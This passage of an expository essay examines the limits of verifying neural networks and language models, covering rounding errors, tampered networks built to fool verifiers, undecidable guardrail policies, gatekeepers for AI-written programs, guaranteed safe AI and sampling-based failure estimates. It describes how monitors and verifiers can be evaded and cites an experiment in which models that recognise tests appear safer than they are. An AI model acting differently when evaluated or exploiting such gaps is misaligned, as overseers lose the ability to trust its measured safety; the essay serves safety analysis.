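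There are 3^150 ways to alter 150 values this way, or about 4 × 10^71. To avoid trying them all, Huang and colleagues assumed that the features of a picture are independent, so that the program could alter one small group of values at a time. With 15 groups of ten values, for instance, it would try only 15 × 3^10 = 885,735 combinations. But the search could miss a change in the label that occurs only when two groups are altered together.

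They also needed each step to be *minimal*, meaning roughly that no smaller step within it would reveal a change of label that its two ends miss. Checking the ends is then enough. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that calculating minimal steps is impractical, but without them, checking the ends can miss a change of label. In one of their examples, a network with two inputs gave the same label at nine points spaced one unit apart, although the label changed elsewhere in the square those points covered. A search in the first hidden layer found the change.

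A rate limit would have prevented this mistake. If the label changes somewhere in a cell, the margin at the centre can't be greater than L h / 2, so the cell fails the test. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes later searches that use such a limit to make the continuous problem finite. These searches are set up as a game in which one player picks a feature of the picture and the other alters it. The game gives a pair of bounds on the distance to the nearest picture with a different label.

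The strongest verifiers now use branch and bound on a whole continuous box of inputs instead of stepping through altered pictures. For one network, Zhou and colleagues found that recalculating every bound in a smaller box could take ten seconds, while updating stored formulas took 0.3 seconds.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most of these proofs concern exact real-number arithmetic, but the computer rounds its results. A machine that keeps three significant digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, so (100 + 0.4) − 100 gives 0, while (100 − 100) + 0.4 gives 0.4. Real computers keep more digits, but their results also depend on the order of operations, which can vary with the processor, the software and the number of inputs a program handles together.

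A property can therefore be true of the mathematical function and false of the program. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of a ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

In exact arithmetic, a larger x always gives a larger result. This isn't always true in 32-bit arithmetic, where an x of 15 gives 0.9375 but an x of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994.

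In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built digit-reading networks that behave differently depending on how the computer does the arithmetic. One labelled 98.11 per cent of test pictures correctly in one number format and 0.11 per cent in another. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least one of these networks. They designed the networks to make verifiers fail, so this doesn't indicate how often ordinary networks have the problem. But the results show that a proof assuming real-number arithmetic offers no protection against somebody who can tamper with the weights and knows where the network will run.

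#### How rounding affects the rate limit

Murray looked for the same problem in ordinary networks and found a milder version. The certifier under test did its own calculations exactly, so any mistake had to come from rounding in the network. It issued false certificates, but only for changes of about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the usual distances, Murray's search found no false certificate for any test picture. After Murray altered the digit network's weights to make rounding errors grow, the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures, and at least 24 of those certificates were false.

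Raising the rate limit can't fix this. If a program rounds its result to the nearest hundredth, then 0.0049 becomes 0 and 0.0051 becomes 0.01. Two inputs on either side of 0.005 can be as close together as anyone likes, and the outputs will still differ by 0.01. Murray therefore kept the rate limit for exact arithmetic and calculated a separate bound, E, on the rounding errors at the original picture and throughout its neighbourhood. The rule becomes

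margin > L × ε + E.

The same correction applies to a grid, where the margin at each centre must exceed L h / 2 + E. Smaller cells reduce the first term but leave much of the rounding error E. Where the margin is smaller than this error, no grid is fine enough.

This allowance costs little for most of the six networks that Murray tested, but a great deal for one. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that the rule certified for three of them:

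| Pictures | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | After measuring the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Small colour photographs | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network at higher precision and used the results to tighten E. The second and third networks have the same design, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. The photographs have 3,072 input values, which are large compared with the changes being certified, so the bound on rounding errors is large too. With 16-bit numbers, the method could not certify any picture on any network.

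#### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to give a verifier the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems written in the programming language C, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They already knew the right answer to most of the problems. With 15 minutes for each problem, the verifiers gave a correct answer 11 per cent of the time on average and a wrong one 3 per cent of the time. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but was wrong on 121 problems. ESBMC was right on 162 and wrong on none.

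Size was the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42 per cent of the problems about single layers, which had at most ten inputs, but less than 10 per cent in every group of problems about whole networks. In one group, the only networks for which ESBMC could prove that a property held had four units in each layer. Verifiers that assume real-number arithmetic, however, have settled queries about a network with 138 million parameters. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 problems but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version made no errors but solved 114.

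For the networks with only one input, running the program on every possible value worked better than using a verifier. Manino and colleagues had already established the right answers for the 16 curve-fitting networks by trying every 32-bit value, but no verifier settled more than 45 of the 96 problems about them. An exhaustive check on the deployed code also includes every rounding error. Jia and Rinard give this as a reason to round the inputs to a short list, as long as the check uses the same program that will run in the aircraft or an exact simulation of it.

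### Neighbouring inputs and neighbouring positions

A rate limit helps only if neighbouring cases usually have the same answer. Photographs of a stop sign that differ slightly in brightness should get the same label, but chess positions that differ by one square often have different results. Suppose White has a king on a1 and a rook, Black has only a king, on e5, and it is Black's turn. If the rook is on d4, Black captures it and the game is a draw. If the rook is one square to the left, on c4, Black can't reach it in one move and White can force checkmate.

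In Nim, changing the size of any one pile turns a lost position into a won one. If the pile sizes of a lost position are written in binary, one above the other, every column has an even number of 1s. Changing one pile changes at least one of its digits, which leaves at least one column with an odd number. For instance, two piles of three are lost for the player to move, but taking one object from either pile leaves a won position.

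The rule for cells is useless here. If a won position has the value 1, a lost one has the value −1, and a change to one pile counts as one step, then the value can change by 2 in a single step, so the rate limit is 2. From a position with value 1, the rule guarantees a positive value only within half a step, and the only position in that range is the one already checked.

Even if a network is smooth, playing a game perfectly requires its choice of move to change somewhere between two positions that require different moves, just as a classifier's label must change somewhere between a cat and a dog. A proof that the choice stays the same around one position could cover inputs that never occur in a game, such as one that represents nine-tenths of a rook on d4 and one-tenth on c4.

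Solvers can still settle many positions together, but they have to find a similarity other than closeness. The lost positions in Nim share a pattern in the binary digits of their pile sizes, even though no two of them differ in only one pile. A verifier of image networks can start from the distance between pictures, without having to find a similarity first. But distance is a good guide only if the network's rate limit is low, and Huang and colleagues' altered stop sign shows that a network's answer can change when a person's would not.

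## Whether a language model's behaviour can be listed and judged

An exhaustive check needs a fixed set of cases and a right answer for each. The rules of tic-tac-toe supply both, and so does Sketchpad's table of 2,446 views. Checking a language model's ordinary behaviour in the same way would require someone to define the cases and say which outputs are right.

A game solver can usually ignore how the players reached a position, which is why tic-tac-toe has far fewer positions than ways to play. Each token a language model produces depends on its whole context, meaning all the text it has received and written so far. Two conversations that end with the same question can get different answers because of something near the beginning. The equivalent of a position is therefore the entire context. Different histories almost never lead to the same context, so the number of cases grows like the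 number of ways to play a game rather than the number of positions.

The list is longer still for an agent, which is a language model that can run commands and use other software. The same command can return different files on different days, so a complete list of cases would have to include every state of every file, website and person the agent might deal with.

### A model that passes any finite set of tests

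Sketchpad's certificate covers sums of every length because each step reads only three cells. Mohsenvand's Theorem 2 shows that if steps can also read earlier steps, then for every finite set of tests, some model passes them all but makes a mistake on a longer run.

The proof uses a very easy task. The model keeps track of a state, either u or v, and must write the same state again after each event, which appears in the context as a. It starts in state u, so the right output is always u. The model gives each possible output a score and picks the highest. Two parts of the model contribute to the scores:

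1. A lookup finds the latest state in the context and adds R to that state's score. On its own, this would always give the right output.
2. An attention head takes a weighted average over the context and adds the result to the score of v. Each a has the value 4R, and every other token has the value 0.

The context begins with a special token that has the value 0 but a very large weight, W. All other tokens have a weight of 1. The head therefore adds

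4Rk / (W + n)

to the score of v, where n is the number of tokens after the special one and k is how many of them are a's.

While the context is short, W keeps this amount close to 0, and the model correctly writes u. As the run goes on, about half of the tokens are a's, so the amount rises towards 2R. Once it passes R, v has the higher score and the model writes v. From then on the lookup also favours v, so the model never recovers.

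Whoever builds the model can choose W to delay the error until after the longest test. If that test has M tokens, W = 3M + 5 is large enough. For tests of up to 100 tokens, W is 305, and the first error comes at step 152. By then there are 310 tokens after the special one, including 154 a's, so the head adds 616/615 of R. One step earlier it added 612/613 of R, just too little. Longer tests don't help, because a larger W delays the error further. Mohsenvand also gives a version that is right for the first N steps and wrong at the next, for any N.

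This strengthens the black-box argument. A checker could in principle try every input in a finite set, but could never finish testing runs of every length. However, the theorem doesn't show that training produces such models, and anyone who read the weights could find W and calculate when the error would occur.

Mohsenvand also proves that checking each step once is enough for runs of any length if earlier text never changes any score by as much as half the smallest margin. Somebody would have to prove that the model in question stays within that limit.

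Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove a limit of a related kind. If a transformer has L layers and n tokens in its context, changing one earlier token changes its output by at most

C × (ln n)^(L − 1) / n,

where C is a constant that depends on the model. This shrinks towards zero in very long contexts. With 24 layers, however, it keeps growing until the context reaches about ten billion tokens, so it is little use at ordinary lengths. It also applies to a change in one token, whereas Mohsenvand's attention head adds up small contributions from many.

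### Agents and the halting problem

Qiao and colleagues also show that an agent can do more than the model inside it. A single transformer that stores numbers with fixed precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of arbitrary length, because the signals that mark each token's position eventually repeat and very small attention weights round to zero. But an agent that runs such transformers in a loop with external memory and simple tools can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory can.

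That makes some questions about agents impossible to answer in general. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose somebody tells an agent to run a program and delete a file if the program ever stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether the agent would delete the file could also determine whether any given program stops.

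*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI system and decides which may run. One example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and "opens the safe" if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and that is an open problem. Nobody has found such a number below 4 × 10^18, so any feasible test run would make the program look safe.

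A gatekeeper that watches for long enough will catch every violation of the rule "never open the safe", but no system of checkable evidence can certify every program that obeys it. The rule "answer every request eventually" is even harder to check. A finite record can't confirm that a program obeys it, because there is always another request, and can't confirm a violation, because a late answer may still come.

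### When a guardrail can be perfect

Developers often put a filter, or guard, between a language model and its users. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning an algorithm can work out whether any given string is forbidden.

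| What the policy forbids | Can an exact guard exist? |
|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic, and no true ones | No |
| Programs that would perform a harmful action | No |
| Instructions that would lead a perfectly obedient reader to a harmful action | No |

The imaginary reader in the last row follows every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory, so the result in that row isn't a theorem about persuading people.

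When a policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many strings. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Better engineering can't change this, and neither can using another language model as the guard.

Amer and colleagues note that an exact guard still exists in principle if outputs have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many outputs and a table can list the forbidden ones. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the right table for every maximum length.

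A monitor that can inspect and block each action before it happens can also perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions. To prevent a program from deleting files, it only has to detect a delete command when it comes, not predict whether the program will ever issue one. This doesn't work if the ban is on delivering certain texts and the policy that defines them is undecidable, because the monitor would then have to judge each text.

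A guard can also have a low average error, even for an undecidable policy. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for more than, say, 99.9 per cent of outputs. A guard that passed only the permitted strings in that set would never pass a forbidden output and would wrongly block a permitted one less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But building it would require knowing which strings in the set are permitted, and no algorithm can determine that for every finite set.

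The hard cases may also be rare. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were mainly programs designed to defeat the checker. This is more reassuring about problems that arise by accident than about those an attacker creates.

### Small transformers with enormous shortest inputs

Even when an algorithm can always answer a question, doing so may take far too long. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied small transformers that accept or reject strings, and showed that the shortest string one accepts can be extremely long.

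Their network checks a log of a simple machine that counts in binary. Each row records the machine's memory, about 2^n cells, after one step. Each entry is labelled with its column. To check an entry, the network uses attention to find the latest earlier entry with the same label, which is the cell directly above, and compares the two. It also compares neighbouring cells. The network accepts only a complete and correct log, and it can stay small because a column label needs only about n bits. The machine takes at least 2^(2^n) steps to finish counting, so for n = 10 the shortest accepted string has more than 10^308 rows.

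This network rejects every shorter string, so testing it on those strings can't distinguish it from a network that never accepts anything. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that telling these two kinds of network apart is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two networks always agree. In the worst case, the memory needed grows exponentially with the size of the network. The problem is therefore at least as hard as finding the winner in chess on boards of any size, which is EXPTIME-complete.

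These are worst-case results about an idealised transformer. Its input can be of any length, and each of its attention heads picks out a single position, whereas heads in ordinary language models average over many. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness of ordinary transformers to future work. They also suggest looking for classes of transformer that can't hold such large counters, since those classes might be easier to verify.

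### What a finite context window changes

Real language models have a context window, a maximum number of tokens they can read at once, and real computers have limited memory. With a fixed window there are finitely many contexts, a string with 10^308 rows won't fit, and a checker could in principle run the model on every context. To that extent, infinite runs and undecidable policies are irrelevant to real models.

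But there are far too many contexts to check. The model in Sketchpad has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so even a window of 1,000 tokens allows

248,320^1000 ≈ 10^5395

contexts. The budget used earlier in this comparison ran out at prompts of four tokens, with a smaller vocabulary.

Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion about programs. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it hasn't opened the safe after 2^m steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so the gatekeeper can clear it. With one kilobyte of memory, this check could take up to 10^2466 steps.

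A checker that is always right must take on the order of 2^m steps on some programs, and it must use more memory than the programs it judges. To see why, imagine a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the verdict is "safe", the program does something unsafe, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives before the time limit is therefore wrong. A faster checker has to answer "don't know" in some cases, as neural network verifiers do when they run out of time.

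For an agent, the window limits only what the model reads at each step. The agent can save notes to a file and read them later, so its run can depend on far more text than fits in the window. A checker could handle this as Sketchpad does, by showing that the model gives the right output for every possible window. But Sketchpad has only 2,446 views to check, while the model has 10^5395 possible windows, and the checker would also need to know the right output for each one.

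### Where the right answers would come from

Retrograde analysis needs no outside source of correct answers because the rules of a game fix the result of every finished position. A conversation has no final position with a result that everyone accepts, and whether it was harmful may depend on what somebody does a week later.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. A precise version of this rule would need a very detailed model of the world, because the effect of advice depends on many facts outside the conversation. The same advice about a medicine could help one reader and injure another who takes a second drug. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but a checker would then need a reliable way to tell what the network believes. A rule requiring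 honesty would raise the same problem, because honesty depends on whether the speaker believes the statement.

An oracle can be missing for different reasons:

| What someone wants to know | Do people agree what makes an answer right? | Is there an algorithm that finds it? | Is it fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins from any tic-tac-toe position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who wins from any chess position | Yes | Yes | No |
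| Whether any given statement of arithmetic is true | Yes | No | – |
| Whether a chatbot's advice is harmless | No | – | – |

More computing power could help only with chess. For advice, people would first have to settle what they mean by "harmless".

### Writing a specification anyway

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers write such definitions formally. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to bound the probability that it fails to. The world model and the specification correspond to a game's rules, and the verifier corresponds to the solver.

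They rank specifications from level 0, meaning no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every context. At level 1, human judges rely on their intuitions. At level 2, an AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 covers limited properties that engineers already routinely write by hand in a formal language, such as a requirement that a drone stay within a safe region.

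#### The case for specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance that the most dangerous systems are safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

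A formal model also makes it possible to calculate how much an uncertain assumption matters. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each one. The system then meets its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37 per cent. Reducing ε to 0.00001 raises it to 99 per cent.

Critics object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make an accurate model easier to build.

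A specification can also make it unnecessary to trust the AI system that does the work. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) describes how this could apply to computer-aided design, where a program can measure a part's geometry and reject the part if it doesn't meet an approved specification. The checker may reject some good designs, but as long as it never accepts a bad one, the AI system producing the designs doesn't have to be reliable.

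#### The case against relying on them

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that written principles and similar methods move the difficulty to writing the specification, which may not capture what people intended. Proving that a system meets the specification can't reveal this kind of mistake, because the proof doesn't test the specification itself.

The world model can be wrong as well. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI systems that control robots, points out that a program can meet a correct specification and still act unsafely if a sensor is wrong or an action doesn't have its expected effect.

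People are especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the proof to cover them all. This avoids predicting what people will do, but it could weaken the guarantee, as worst-case assumptions did in Gross and colleagues' proofs. For example, almost no advice could be proved harmless if the proof had to cover anything a reader might do with it.

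Blocking too much can also do harm. Amer and colleagues note that a guard may withhold a warning or remedy that somebody needs, so even perfect enforcement of a policy doesn't show that the policy is good.

An agreed specification of harmless advice can't serve as an oracle in the way the rules of chess do, even though people agreed on those rules too. The rules of chess define what winning is, so they can't be wrong about who won. Advice can injure someone even if the specification permits it, so the specification can be wrong about what is harmless.

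#### What happened to the proposal

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas. It suggests turning parts of what a network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. It compares this with a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises their mother as they do. Nobody has a specification for tasks like recognising one's mother.

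*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their own world models in a form a verifier can analyse, and correct them as they gain experience. This could save people from writing the models by hand, but somebody would still have to decide what the agent must not do.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of the idea among these projects, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that it would no longer fund a team to train specialised AI systems for the programme, because general models were improving so quickly, and would put more effort into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

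Ammann set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. International agreement to put powerful AI systems behind a verified gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Neither change was made because specifications are difficult to write. But a firewall is much easier to specify than a chatbot, because engineers can state which connections it should allow.

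Ammann expects the specifications to matter more as AI systems take over finding proofs. People will then need to trust mainly the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Both involve choices about how much risk is acceptable, and the programme is looking for ways to let the people affected help make those choices.

### Estimating a failure rate from samples

Without a complete list, testers can still estimate how often a model fails. Suppose it fails on a proportion p of the inputs from some source. The probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

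(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean set of tests would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher.

The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in this formula, so a clean sample of 3,000 gives the same bound whether there are a million possible prompts or 10^5395.

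Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and reviewers find no harmful replies in a random sample of 3,000. The developer can conclude that at most about one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, which still allows 1,000 harmful conversations a day. To lower that limit to one a day, reviewers would have to check three million conversations and find no harmful replies.

The missing oracle affects this estimate too. If the reviewers recognise only half of all harmful replies, the limit doubles to one conversation in 500. To make that correction, the developer has to know how often the reviewers are wrong, which requires a better source of answers.

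Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. At 95 per cent confidence, the 3/n rule shows only that the rate is below three in a million miles, since a car that failed once every million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. They also warn that the result holds only while conditions stay the same. For example, other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they got used to them.

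Attackers can change the conditions deliberately. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves an attacker, and half of the attackers get a harmful reply. The chatbot then has 50 harmful conversations a day, and a random sample of 3,000 conversations has only a 14 per cent chance of including one. If a successful method spreads and attackers account for one conversation in 100, the failure rate rises to one in 200, five times the developer's limit, although the model hasn't changed. Similarly, KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was a poor guide to how it would play against an adversary trained to beat it.

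The model may also behave differently during a test. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on descriptions of evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model able to recognise a test can appear safer than it is. Testers can reduce this problem by sampling real conversations, but only once people are using the model.
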